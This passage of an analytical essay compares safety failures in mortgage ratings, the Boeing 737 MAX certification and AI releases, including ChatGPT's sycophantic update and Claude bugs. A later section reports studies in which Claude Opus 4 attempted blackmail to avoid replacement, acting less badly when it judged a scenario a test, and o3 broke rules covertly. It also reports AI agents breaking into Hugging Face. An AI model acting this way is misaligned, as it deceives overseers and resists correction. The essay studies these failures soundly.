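Banks chose which agencies would rate their deals and paid them for it. A strict agency could lose the business, so agencies had an incentive to be lenient and their ratings were not independent validation. Senator Carl Levin said in a statement published by the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee that the three agencies' combined revenue rose from less than $3 billion in 2002 to more than $6 billion in 2007, mostly from rating complex products. Moody's did not hire enough people to keep up, and banks recruited many of its best analysts. According to National Mortgage Professional's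 *Goldman, Ratings Agencies and Others Blasted in Senate Report for "Crappy" MBS*, staff emails in the Senate report show that some employees knew the ratings would not "hold" and that the agencies delayed tougher criteria. At least one agency also gave triple-A ratings well beyond what its own standard model supported.

Benmelech and Dlugosz found that slices with only one rating did worse than those with more, as expected if banks shopped around for the most lenient agency. But more than 80 percent of the slices had ratings from two or three agencies, so such shopping can explain only a small part of the collapse. Benmelech and Dlugosz put more weight on models that missed risks common to the whole economy, and on bankers' habit of using the same structure for deal after deal, which repeated any error many times.

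The best evidence that the error was honest is that Citigroup, Merrill Lynch and UBS kept large amounts of the supposedly safest slices, and the insurer AIG guaranteed others. These firms suffered some of the biggest losses. A firm that knew the ratings were false would have sold everything it could. HousingWire's *Credit ratings agencies a ‘key cause’ of the financial crisis* reports one agency's defence that it had not foreseen how fast and how far the market would fall.

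That evidence is weaker than it looks, because a bank's employees and its shareholders want different things. A trader paid a bonus for deal volume could keep it after the slices failed. Citigroup's chief executive told the commission that a large holding of highly rated mortgage securities would "not in any way have excited my attention". He may have trusted the ratings while people below him had financial reasons not to question them.

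A lack of data also explains why the agencies were uncertain about correlation, but not why their estimates were so low. Moody's estimated that two mortgage securities would be less closely correlated than two securities backed by credit cards or car loans. A cautious analyst with no evidence would have chosen a high figure. A low figure let the agencies rate a larger slice triple-A, which pleased the banks. As with JPMorgan's spreadsheet, nobody complains about an error that makes an asset look safer. Incentives therefore seem to explain the direction of the error better than a lack of data does, while the shared models and data seem to explain why it spread so widely and why nobody could prove it wrong.

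Better incentives would probably have led somebody at a rating agency to calculate what would happen to the top slices if house prices fell everywhere, which was not hard to do. But better incentives would not have supplied the missing data, and even an honest agency might have decided that a national fall was too unlikely to matter.

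## The Boeing 737 MAX: a design fault that passed certification

In March 2017 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified Boeing's 737 MAX with a fault that led to two crashes and killed 346 people. Nobody had the job of checking a whole mortgage security, from the original loans to the top slice, but a government regulator must certify a whole airliner before it can carry paying passengers. Independent investigators also study every serious crash. The resulting safety record is the optimists' best evidence, and LeCun had it in mind when he compared AI to turbojets.

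### Fifty years of safer flying

Between 1968 and 1977, one airline passenger died for every 350,000 boardings worldwide. MIT News' *Study* puts the figure for 2018 to 2022 at one in 13.7 million, which makes flying about 39 times safer. The risk has roughly halved every decade. Both MAX crashes happened in the latest period, but flying was still safer then than in the decade before. Barnett (2019) reports in *Airline Safety* that in 2017, the year before the first crash, four billion passengers flew and accidents killed seven people.

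IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, reports one fatal accident for every 5.6 million flights from 2021 to 2025, compared with one for every 3.5 million from 2012 to 2016. Single years vary a lot because the numbers are so small. IATA counted one fatal accident in 2023, seven in 2024 and eight in 2025. The 2025 accidents killed 394 people on board, more than three quarters of them in two crashes.

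Arnold Barnett, the MIT professor behind the long-run figures, credits better technology, extensive training, and the work of regulators and investigators. His study measured the decline without testing these explanations, but it is easy to see how aviation's habits would help:

- **Independent investigation.** Under international rules, the country where an aircraft crashes investigates, and other countries can send representatives. Australia's ATSB sent one to Indonesia's investigation of the first MAX crash.
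- **Confidential reporting.** In 1974 a TWA crew misunderstood an approach to Washington and hit a mountain. A United crew had narrowly survived the same mistake weeks earlier, but only United's pilots heard about it. Since 1976 American pilots have been able to report such events to NASA, which removes their names and has no power to punish them.
- **Shared data.** Airlines pool their incident records, so they can spot a danger before it causes a crash. IATA used such records to show that reports of fake GPS signals almost tripled between 2023 and 2025.
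- **Mandatory fixes.** When a regulator finds a dangerous fault, it can issue an airworthiness directive, which legally obliges every operator under its authority to correct it.

Three of these practices begin with something going wrong in service. The MAX mainly tested the checks that come earlier.

### How the automatic system worked

In 2011 Boeing was losing ground to a more fuel-efficient Airbus, and it decided to put larger engines on the existing 737 instead of designing a new aircraft. The 737 sat too low for them, so Boeing mounted them further forward and higher up. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 2020) reports that with the engines there, thrust tended to push the nose higher when it was already high, which risked a stall, a sudden loss of lift. In one test manoeuvre, the control column also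 went slack where the rules required smooth resistance.

Boeing tried small metal vanes on the wings, which did not solve the problem, and then turned to software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. It worked like this:

1. A sensor on the side of the nose measured the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.
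2. If the angle was too high while a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up, MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer, an adjustable surface at the tail, to push the nose down.
3. The pilots could move the stabilizer back with switches on the control column. This interrupted MCAS but also reset it.
4. About five seconds after the pilots released the switches, MCAS checked the angle again. If the reading was still too high, it pushed the nose down again.

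A working sensor's reading fell as the nose came down, which ended the cycle. But if the sensor was stuck on a high reading, the cycle could continue indefinitely, because the pilots could not change the reading by changing the aircraft's angle. To stop it, they had to cut electrical power to the stabilizer using two other switches.

The original MCAS could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees at a time. To activate, it also needed a second sign of trouble, a high g-force, which occurs in tight turns at speed. In March 2016 test pilots found that the MAX handled poorly near a stall at low speed, where g-forces are normal. Boeing extended MCAS to those conditions, dropped the g-force requirement, and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, more than four times the original.

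Boeing had already built a safer version of MCAS for its KC-46 military tanker. That version used at least two sensors, had limited power, and moved the stabilizer only once per activation. Pilots could also override it by pulling back on the control column.

### The assumption about pilots

Boeing's safety analysis relied on pilots to stop a false activation quickly. The House committee says federal guidelines allowed them four seconds. The Indonesian accident report, as quoted in AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*, puts the figure at three seconds. Assuming pilots would respond in time, Boeing rated the failure "major", well below "catastrophic". Certification practice does not allow any single fault to cause a catastrophe, so the assumption about pilots helped to make a single sensor acceptable.

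The faulty sensor also made the pilots' job harder. On the Lion Air flight that crashed, it set off a stall warning that shook the control column, along with warnings that the speed and altitude readings disagreed. The pilots had to recognize the runaway stabilizer amid these warnings, and their manuals did not mention MCAS.

Some invented figures show how much this can matter. Suppose a sensor causes a false activation once in a million flights, and one crew in 1,000 reacts too slowly when a stabilizer runs away and nothing else is wrong. The chance of a crash is

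$$10^{-6} \times 10^{-3} = 10^{-9}$$

or one in a billion flights, which sounds very safe. Now suppose the extra alarms cause one crew in five to react too slowly:

$$10^{-6} \times 0.2 = 2 \times 10^{-7}$$

That is one crash in five million flights, or 200 times as many crashes. At that rate, this fault alone would cause fatal crashes about as often as all causes combined did worldwide from 2021 to 2025. The sensor is as reliable and the pilots are as good as before. As with the mortgage models, the mistake is to treat two failures as independent when one makes the other more likely.

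Boeing admitted to the FAA in December 2018 that before certification it had not tested this combination of failures and alarms in a simulator.

### How every check could pass

The FAA asked an international panel of aviation authorities to review the certification. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) found that the documents Boeing submitted never evaluated MCAS as a complete function. Several people approved something reasonable without seeing the rest:

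| Who | What they approved or checked | What they missed |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing's safety analysts | A false activation followed by a quick response | The effects of the stronger 2016 version |
| Boeing's chief project engineer | The 2016 redesign | That MCAS used one sensor and could activate repeatedly |
| An FAA official who dealt with pilot training | Removing MCAS from the pilots' manual | That Boeing had approved the redesign hours earlier |
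| FAA technical staff | What Boeing presented as a change to an existing system | Key details of the system's inputs and power |

The existing system was speed trim, which also adjusted the stabilizer automatically. Boeing denies hiding anything. It told the House committee that it had repeatedly identified MCAS to regulators by name and described it as new, and that FAA staff had watched the expanded version in test flights. The committee accepted that the FAA had some of this information, but the information was spread across different documents and offices. The FAA and Boeing produced 88 papers on special issues with the MAX, and none was specifically about MCAS.

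Boeing employees also did much of the FAA's certification work. American law lets the agency delegate certification tasks to authorised representatives, who work for the manufacturer but are supposed to act for the regulator. By November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the MAX's 91 certification plans. It had originally kept approval of two safety analyses that covered MCAS, but delegated those too in the last few months before certification.

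### Where the warnings stopped

People at Boeing noticed most of the important weaknesses before the first crash. The earliest warning came in November 2012, when a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond to a false activation and judged the result "catastrophic". Boeing recorded this finding in six versions of an internal document between 2015 and 2018. At least four authorised representatives knew about it. No rule required them to tell the FAA, and the House committee found no evidence that anyone did.

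In December 2015 an authorised representative asked whether a single faulty sensor could set off MCAS. Boeing kept the single sensor. After a test flight the following June, someone asked what would happen if the angle reading was wrong, and a colleague wrongly replied that MCAS would shut down immediately. Another engineer asked whether repeated activations were a safety issue. A colleague didn't think so, but added that a pilot fighting MCAS could end up with the stabilizer badly out of position. This later happened on both flights that crashed. These questions ended with a reply from a colleague, and none led to an adequate design change.

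The simulator produced another warning in November 2016. Boeing's chief technical pilot wrote to a colleague that MCAS was "running rampant" in the simulator and that he had unknowingly misled regulators about it. He does not appear to have corrected the record, and two months later he asked the FAA to remove MCAS from a training document as well. (A jury acquitted him of fraud in 2022.)

Boeing also knew that a software error had disabled a warning light on more than 80 percent of the aircraft. The light was supposed to come on when the two angle sensors gave different readings. Boeing missed the error in testing in 2015. It noticed the error in August 2017, then decided to wait until 2020 to fix it, with the agreement of an authorised representative. Staff drafted a notice to airlines but never sent it. Boeing had delivered about 200 aircraft without a working light by the time of the first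 crash. A working light would not have stopped MCAS, but it might have helped mechanics or pilots to suspect the sensor.

The last warning came on 28 October 2018, the day before the crash, on a Lion Air flight from Bali to Jakarta. A mechanic in Bali had replaced an angle sensor with a second-hand one that was wrongly calibrated, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down during the flight. A third pilot who happened to be riding in the cockpit worked out what to do, and the crew regained control by cutting power to the stabilizer. The captain recorded several alerts in the maintenance log but did not mention the runaway stabilizer or the switches used to stop it, so the next crew did not know about either.

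### The first crash and the decision to keep flying

Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta on 29 October and crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes later, killing all 189 people on board. MCAS had activated more than 20 times. In their final report, as summarised in Samoa Observer's *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance*, the Indonesian investigators blamed a combination of design flaws, inadequate training and poor maintenance. They also called both the system's design and its certification inadequate, according to the Phnom Penh Post.

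Identifying the mechanism took less than two weeks. On 6 and 7 November, Boeing and the FAA told pilots how to deal with a runaway stabilizer, but neither mentioned MCAS. The FAA had deleted a reference to it from its draft instructions. Boeing named the system in a message to airlines on 10 November, after some of them had asked. Detection therefore came about 18 months after the first passenger flight in May 2017. If the engineers' questions count as detection, the weaknesses were detected before release.

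In December the FAA estimated that if MCAS was not fixed, the fleet would have about 15 more fatal crashes over its life, killing more than 2,900 people. It let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, and said it did not have the data to justify grounding the aircraft.

The estimate was less alarming to the FAA than it sounds, because it covered the decades the fleet would fly. Fifteen crashes over 30 years would average one every two years, with far fewer in the early years, when there were few aircraft. If the repair arrived within months, another crash before then would have seemed unlikely.

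A simpler calculation gives a different impression. The MAX had crashed once in its first 17 months. If crashes continued at that rate, the chance of another in the following 4.3 months was

$$1 - e^{-4.3/17} \approx 0.22$$

or more than one in five. One crash is poor evidence for a rate, and pilots now had instructions they had lacked before. But the fleet was also growing, and the FAA's lower estimate depended on assumptions about how pilots would respond, which the first crash had just put in doubt. With so much uncertainty and 150 or more people on a typical flight, grounding the MAX until the repair was ready seems the better decision even without hindsight.

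On 10 March 2019 an angle sensor failed on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 soon after take-off. The crew cut power to the stabilizer, as the new instructions said, but could not move it by hand at the speed they were flying. The power came back on, MCAS activated a fourth time, and the aircraft dived into the ground, killing all 157 people on board. China, the European Union and Canada grounded the MAX before the FAA did so on 13 March. Action therefore came about four months after the message that named MCAS. The grounding lasted 20 months. Levin (2020), in *Boeing crashes were the “horrific culmination” of multiple mistakes, House report says*, put Boeing's losses in the billions of dollars.

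### A weakened culture, or the limits of foresight?

The House committee concluded that commercial pressure and a captured regulator had weakened safety, and its evidence of the pressure is strong. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft, or at least $200 million across 200 firm orders, if the FAA required simulator training for pilots moving from the older 737. At a meeting in 2013, Boeing employees worried that emphasising MCAS as a new function might mean "a greater certification and training impact". They agreed to describe it to outsiders as an addition to speed trim, and an authorised representative approved the plan.

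In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 percent of the representatives who responded reported "undue pressure", and 29 percent worried about what would happen if they reported it. In a draft survey from 2020, 49 percent of respondents in the FAA's own safety organisation doubted that anyone would address safety concerns.

The committee's Democratic staff wrote its report, so some caution about its harsher judgements is reasonable. But the Joint Authorities Technical Review, which included experts from nine foreign authorities, also found signs of undue pressure. According to Insurance Journal (2019), the review found that too few FAA specialists worked on the aircraft and that they did not know enough about MCAS.

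The review also contains the best argument for the other interpretation, that some failures are discovered only through accidents, even in a strong safety culture. The same certification process had helped to produce an exceptional safety record, with one airline passenger killed in the United States in more than ten years. Most countries delegate some certification work, and the review did not treat the amount of delegation as dangerous in itself. The standards for pilots' reactions had worked well for decades. As automated systems interact in more complicated ways, an aircraft can satisfy every rule and still be unsafe. An FAA review after the first crash did not find that Boeing had broken any certification rule.

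The emails also look clearer in hindsight than they did at the time. A five-year aircraft programme must produce thousands of technical questions, and most of the worrying ones presumably have good answers.

Still, Boeing could have learned this lesson without a crash. Its tanker had the safeguards, its test pilot had shown that a slow response could be disastrous, and its engineers had asked about the faulty sensor. A few simulator sessions in which ordinary airline crews faced a stuck sensor and all the resulting alarms would probably have exposed the problem. Commercial pressure best explains why nobody ran them, since evidence that pilots struggled would have supported the simulator training that Boeing was trying to avoid. The limits of foresight explain more of the FAA's failure, because it relied on old assumptions and had only fragmentary information. They do not excuse the second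 crash, because by then the FAA knew that the fault could cause a fatal accident.

Barnett's figures would not reveal this failure because he sorts countries by their airlines' safety records. The two crashes therefore counted against Indonesia and Ethiopia, although an American company designed the aircraft and an American agency approved it.

### Reforms up to 2026

The FAA let the MAX return to service in November 2020. MCAS now compares the readings from both angle-of-attack sensors and stays off if they disagree. It activates only once each time the angle becomes too high, and pilots can always overpower it with the control column. They also have to train in a simulator.

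In December 2020 Congress passed a law requiring manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information, including details of systems that move the controls without a pilot's command. The law lets the FAA vet individual employees who act on its behalf and makes it an offence to interfere with their work. These changes address the ways warnings about MCAS failed to reach the regulator.

Changing the culture has been harder. In January 2024 a panel blew off the side of an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight because workers at Boeing's factory had not replaced four bolts, though nobody died. The FAA grounded the affected aircraft the next day, without waiting for a second accident, and later limited how many MAX jets Boeing could build. In February an expert review ordered by Congress found a disconnect between Boeing's senior managers and other staff over safety. It also found that some employees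 doubted they could raise concerns without retaliation.

In 2019 the FAA took over the final safety sign-off for each new MAX from Boeing. In September 2025 it decided to let Boeing do this again for some aircraft, in alternate weeks, while its own inspectors handled the rest.

Accident investigation also remains uneven. IATA reported in March 2026 that countries had properly completed only 63 percent of the reports they owed on accidents from 2019 to 2023. The share ranged from 81 percent in Russia and its neighbours to 19 percent in Africa. IATA has set up a single database of safety recommendations from the finished reports, but it can't include lessons from unfinished investigations.

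## ChatGPT's flattering update and other faults found after AI releases

Airlines could not fly the 737 MAX for 20 months while Boeing repaired it and regulators checked the work, but an AI company can replace its product for hundreds of millions of people in a day. OpenAI did so in April 2025, when it withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT flatter its users, four days after the release began. That speed is good evidence for the kind of iterative refinement LeCun describes. But such refinement depends on users noticing a fault and disliking it, and some of the people whom chatbots have allegedly harmed liked what the chatbots told them.

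### How approval became a training signal

The update changed GPT-4o, which was ChatGPT's default model at the time. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company makes such updates. Engineers train a base model on examples of ideal answers and then use reinforcement learning. During reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The scores reflect whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it.

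The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also included fresher data and changes to the model's memory of past conversations. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

Some invented scores show how this can happen. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 8 points and a flattering answer 6, while users' clicks give them 5 and 9. If clicks have a weight of *w* in the total, the scores are

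$$\text{honest} = 8(1-w) + 5w = 8 - 3w$$

$$\text{flattering} = 6(1-w) + 9w = 6 + 3w$$

If a change raises *w* from 0 to 0.2, the honest answer still outscores the flattering one, 7.4 to 6.6. A second change of the same size would also look harmless if engineers tested it alone. Together, the two changes raise *w* to 0.4, and the flattering answer wins, 7.2 to 6.8. This would be an emergent failure, because each change works as intended until somebody combines them. It also fits Wentworth's warning about training on human approval.

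### The checks before release

OpenAI's automated tests of the update's maths, coding, chat and personality generally gave good results. Its safety tests dealt mostly with malicious users and high-stakes questions on subjects such as suicide and health. A small number of users tried the update in an A/B test, which compares how people respond to two versions of a product, and they seemed to like it. None of these tests measured sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear, although OpenAI's published rules for its models discouraged it.

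The A/B test was especially unlikely to expose the problem because OpenAI was judging the model by users' approval, which had also helped to train it. A larger trial would only have made the company more confident. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that people in the trial were also more likely to return to ChatGPT daily, which product managers counted as success.

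OpenAI's staff also talked to the model before release, a step they call a "vibe check". The company says that some of these expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who interviewed more than 40 current and former employees for the *New York Times*, report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the update too eager to validate users, and that staff set up a chat channel to discuss its sycophancy. Both accounts could be accurate if that discussion never reached the formal test results.

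If the employees are right, people at OpenAI had identified the fault before release, as some of Boeing's engineers had with MCAS. The managers weighed favourable numbers against a vague complaint and relied on the numbers, which OpenAI has since called the wrong decision. A direct test for sycophancy, like the one OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had developed in 2022, would have given the testers a number to support their case.

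### Four days or five months

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Users complained at once. One asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. By Sunday, about three days after the release began, OpenAI had detected the problem and decided to withdraw the update. Within hours, on Sunday night, it changed the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

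The late-March version that OpenAI restored was also flattering. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the last couple of updates had made ChatGPT "too sycophant-y and annoying". Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI didn't want to go back further because the March version was better at maths, science and coding than earlier ones. In March, Altman had also received puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had, and he had asked colleagues to look into them. OpenAI did not introduce a less validating default model, GPT-5, until August, about five months later if the emails count as the first sign of the problem.

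The company's first explanation, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. The second announced changes to the release process:

- Tests for sycophancy became part of it.
- Deception, unreliability and a bad personality could now block a release, even when the only evidence was testers' judgement and the A/B results looked good.
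- Some updates would go first to volunteers willing to give direct feedback.
- OpenAI would announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations.

The new power to block a release matters most, because the April failure was a decision to overrule a warning, but it is also the hardest to verify from outside. Commercial pressure hasn't gone away. In October 2025, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT warned staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5 percent by the end of the year.

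### Users who noticed before the tests did

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic's Claude models became less reliable at ordinary work. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) traces this to three bugs in the systems that run the models. From 5 August, some requests went to servers set up for much longer inputs. Later that month, a wrong setting on one type of chip made Claude occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. A third bug sometimes removed the most likely next word from the list of candidates.

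The third bug came from a defect in a compiler, the software that translates programs into instructions for a chip. A workaround for a related problem had accidentally hidden the defect since December 2024. Engineers removed the workaround in August because they thought they had fixed the cause.

Users noticed the bugs first, and in *Model output quality* (2025), a public incident log, Anthropic thanks them for detailed reports that helped isolate the causes. One of the bugs, a routing error, lasted 30 days. It initially affected 0.8 percent of requests to the Sonnet 4 model, but a routine change in how servers divided the work raised this to 16 percent in the worst hour.

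Anthropic says its tests missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Average scores would also have hidden it. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions and a model working normally gets 80 percent of them right. Chance alone typically moves the score by 1.3 points. If the model gets only 70 percent right on questions sent to the wrong server, misrouting 16 percent of the test lowers the score by 1.6 points, which is barely distinguishable from chance. Misrouting 0.8 percent lowers it by less than a tenth of a point. But when a user's first message went to the wrong server, the next ones were likely to go there too, so some people got one poor answer after another, which gave them much better evidence of a fault than the average score could provide.

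InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes a programmer who was struck by the apparent lack of unit tests, which check small pieces of code separately. The criticism seems fair for the compiler bug, since engineers can calculate which word should rank first and compare that with the code's output. Anthropic promised more sensitive tests and said it would run them continuously on the live service.

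The following spring, users again noticed faults that tests had missed. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three more changes that made its programming tool worse in March and April 2026. One was meant to delete old reasoning once from any session that had been idle for an hour. Because of a bug, it kept deleting reasoning for the rest of the session, so Claude kept working without the record of why it had started. The bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated tests, and use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated experiments had made it harder to reproduce inside the company. The bug took 15 days to fix.

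Anthropic later asked two of its models to review the faulty code. The newer one, Opus 4.7, found the bug when given all the relevant code, but its predecessor did not. AI reviewers had already found decades-old bugs elsewhere, so they may catch more of these faults before release. For now, Anthropic credits its users with catching them. Programmers are unusually good at noticing faults because bad code tends to fail in front of them. Someone whose chatbot agrees with a delusion gets no such warning, and may even think the chatbot has improved.

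### What the states allege

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of eight US states sued OpenAI in separate state courts. Florida had sued in June. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, explain that the states mainly accuse OpenAI of deceiving the public by saying ChatGPT was safe when it wasn't. The states allege that ChatGPT encouraged paranoia and delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. They also cite its sycophancy and imitation of emotion as evidence that OpenAI tried to make people dependent on it, and accuse the company of rushing out models with too little safety testing.

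OpenAI replied, in *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system can be perfect. It told Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, that teenagers who use ChatGPT average under 15 minutes a day on it, and that nearly nine in ten of them use it for purposes such as learning or finding information. OpenAI introduced a version for teenagers with stronger protections in August 2026. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) notes that every incident in the lawsuits may predate that version. It also reports that Common Sense Media, a watchdog group, found that some of the new protections don't work as intended.

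The courts have yet to test these allegations. A separate inquiry by 42 attorneys general is at an early stage, and Uko, writing for Tom's Hardware, described it as information-gathering rather than a finding of wrongdoing. But OpenAI's figures on average use don't rule out the central allegation, because the average could be 15 minutes even if ChatGPT does a great deal of harm to a few people who talk to it for hours a day.

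The journalists Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. One of the dead was Adam Raine, a Californian teenager whose parents sued OpenAI in August 2025. The company then acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations.

### Why this harm is hard to count

Fifty cases among hundreds of millions of users justify an investigation, but they can't show how many of the crises would have happened anyway, because delusions and suicide were common long before chatbots. Heart attacks among people taking Vioxx posed the same problem.

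After releasing GPT-5, OpenAI analysed a sample of conversations and estimated that 0.07 percent of its users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, equivalent to about 560,000 people. The figure has no comparison group. If 0.06 percent of the same people would have shown those signs without ChatGPT, the product would account for 80,000 of them. If 0.07 percent would have, it would account for none. To tell these rates apart with 95 percent confidence and an 80 percent chance of success, researchers would need roughly

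$$n \approx \frac{7.84 \times (0.0007 + 0.0006)}{(0.0007 - 0.0006)^2} \approx 1{,}000{,}000$$

people in each group. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran a month-long study in 2024 with 981 people, too few to expect even one such case. It found that the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. People largely chose how much to talk, however, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use.

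Like a delayed drug effect, the harm may build up over weeks of exposure, and it can reach someone other than the user. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* covers a private suit over such harm. OpenAI said it had suspended the relevant accounts and kept improving how ChatGPT responds to signs of distress. A test that grades single answers can miss this harm, just as a drug trial could miss a delayed effect if it ended after the first dose. Stanford psychiatrists who tested GPT-5 in October 2025 found that it did better than its predecessor but still could not detect harmful patterns over a longer conversation.

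A chatbot is harder to study than a drug in that it can change while people are using it. Thalidomide stayed the same molecule for four years, but OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in the model's first year. By the time anyone notices an effect, the people affected may have used several versions.

A chatbot is much easier to study in another respect. OpenAI could give a new version to a random half of its users and keep the other half on the old one for two months. The trial would have to stop early if one version looked dangerous. Any large difference in later distress between the groups would be due to the version. The company's A/B tests already divide users this way, but in April 2025 they measured approval and return visits. Counting hospital admissions or deaths would also require medical records, perhaps through a system like the FDA's Sentinel.

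Searching conversations for signs of harm intrudes on users' privacy. When the crises of early 2025 began, OpenAI was searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not for signs of self-harm or distress. It now also looks for suicide and self-harm. Many users would reasonably object to a company studying their most personal conversations, and Anthropic's own privacy rules slowed its search for the 2025 bugs. But a company that doesn't look for this kind of harm will learn about it from journalists and plaintiffs.

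### When the product can recognise a test

Even a well-designed test is misleading if the product behaves differently while being tested. Jia Tan programmed the XZ backdoor to stay inactive when it detected certain analysis tools. An AI model can behave differently during a test without anyone planning it, because the test scenario is part of its input and is often recognizable as invented.

In the 2025 study *Agentic Misalignment*, Anthropic's researchers put AI models in a fictional company and gave them access to compromising information about a manager who planned to replace them. In one variation, the researchers told Claude Opus 4 to consider first whether the scenario was a test. It attempted blackmail in 55.1 percent of the runs where it stated that the scenario was real, and in 6.5 percent of the runs where it stated that the scenario was a test.

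The two sets of runs may have differed in other ways, so the gap doesn't prove that recognising the test caused the better behaviour. Later that year, Schoen and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI reported stronger evidence in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They trained OpenAI's o3 model not to break rules covertly, and its rate of covert rule-breaking in tests fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent. But they also found causal evidence that awareness of being tested reduces such behaviour, so some of the improvement may not carry over to ordinary use.

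The effect on a test result can be large. Suppose Claude Opus 4 recognised nine tests in ten, and took every real situation to be real. Its measured rate of blackmail would be

$$0.9 \times 6.5\% + 0.1 \times 55.1\% \approx 11\%$$

against a true rate of 55 percent. Repeating the test thousands of times would only make the 11 percent more precise. The scenario was deliberately extreme, and neither figure predicts how often Claude would blackmail anyone in practice, but the arithmetic applies to any behaviour that depends on whether the model recognises a test.

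Companies therefore have to rely more on watching their models in real use. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that overseeing frontier models is getting harder.

### Outside evaluators and three dismissals

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. In October, OpenAI told Fortune that it was reviewing misaligned models and had found nothing else close to the July incident. California sued OpenAI in November. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed warning signs and learned of the attack only from the victim.

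Both companies have since given outsiders more access. *An update on independent evaluators*, published by Anthropic in October 2026, announced that the company would give six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. These organizations publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

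These arrangements go well beyond what Boeing's regulators had, since the FAA often saw only what the company's employees chose to present. Anthropic compared its METR visitors to resident bank examiners. This slightly overstates METR's position, because bank examiners have legal powers and METR is there by invitation. An embedded evaluator can publish a warning, but the company still decides whether to release the model, whereas Frances Kelsey could keep thalidomide off the American market until the evidence satisfied her.

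METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* reported in October 2026 that OpenAI had not been monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when outside testing began. The same month, OpenAI said in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* that it now monitors every such run and every evaluation for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. An independent reviewer found a serious gap and the company corrected it, which is how optimists expect safety culture to work. OpenAI also deserves credit for giving the testers deep access.

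OpenAI's treatment of its own staff is harder to judge. On 9 October it announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, the company said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on sensitive information, which it called a "breach of trust". All three dispute that and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and he said talking to METR was his job. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

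Outsiders can't settle this without knowing what the researchers shared and what the rules allowed. An AI company has good reasons to protect its secrets, and OpenAI's agreement with METR a month later suggests that it did not object to METR's work in general. But the three researchers wrote that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. If they are right, the damage could offset some of the benefit of embedded evaluators. Employees were the first to sense that something was wrong with the April 2025 update, but they had no test result to prove it, and people can easily keep such doubts to themselves.

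## What wider studies show about reporting, near misses and whistleblowers

Employees at OpenAI, Boeing and AXA Rosenberg noticed faults before outsiders did, but a few famous cases can't show how often staff speak up or how much it helps. Psychologists, economists and sociologists have tried to measure both. They have found some evidence that safety culture helps, though mostly in preventing a more visible kind of harm.

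### Does a good safety culture mean fewer accidents?

Researchers usually measure safety culture through safety climate, which is what employees say in a survey about how seriously their organisation takes safety. They then correlate the answers with the number of injuries. A correlation of 0 means that climate does not help predict injuries, and −1 would mean that a better climate always went with fewer injuries.

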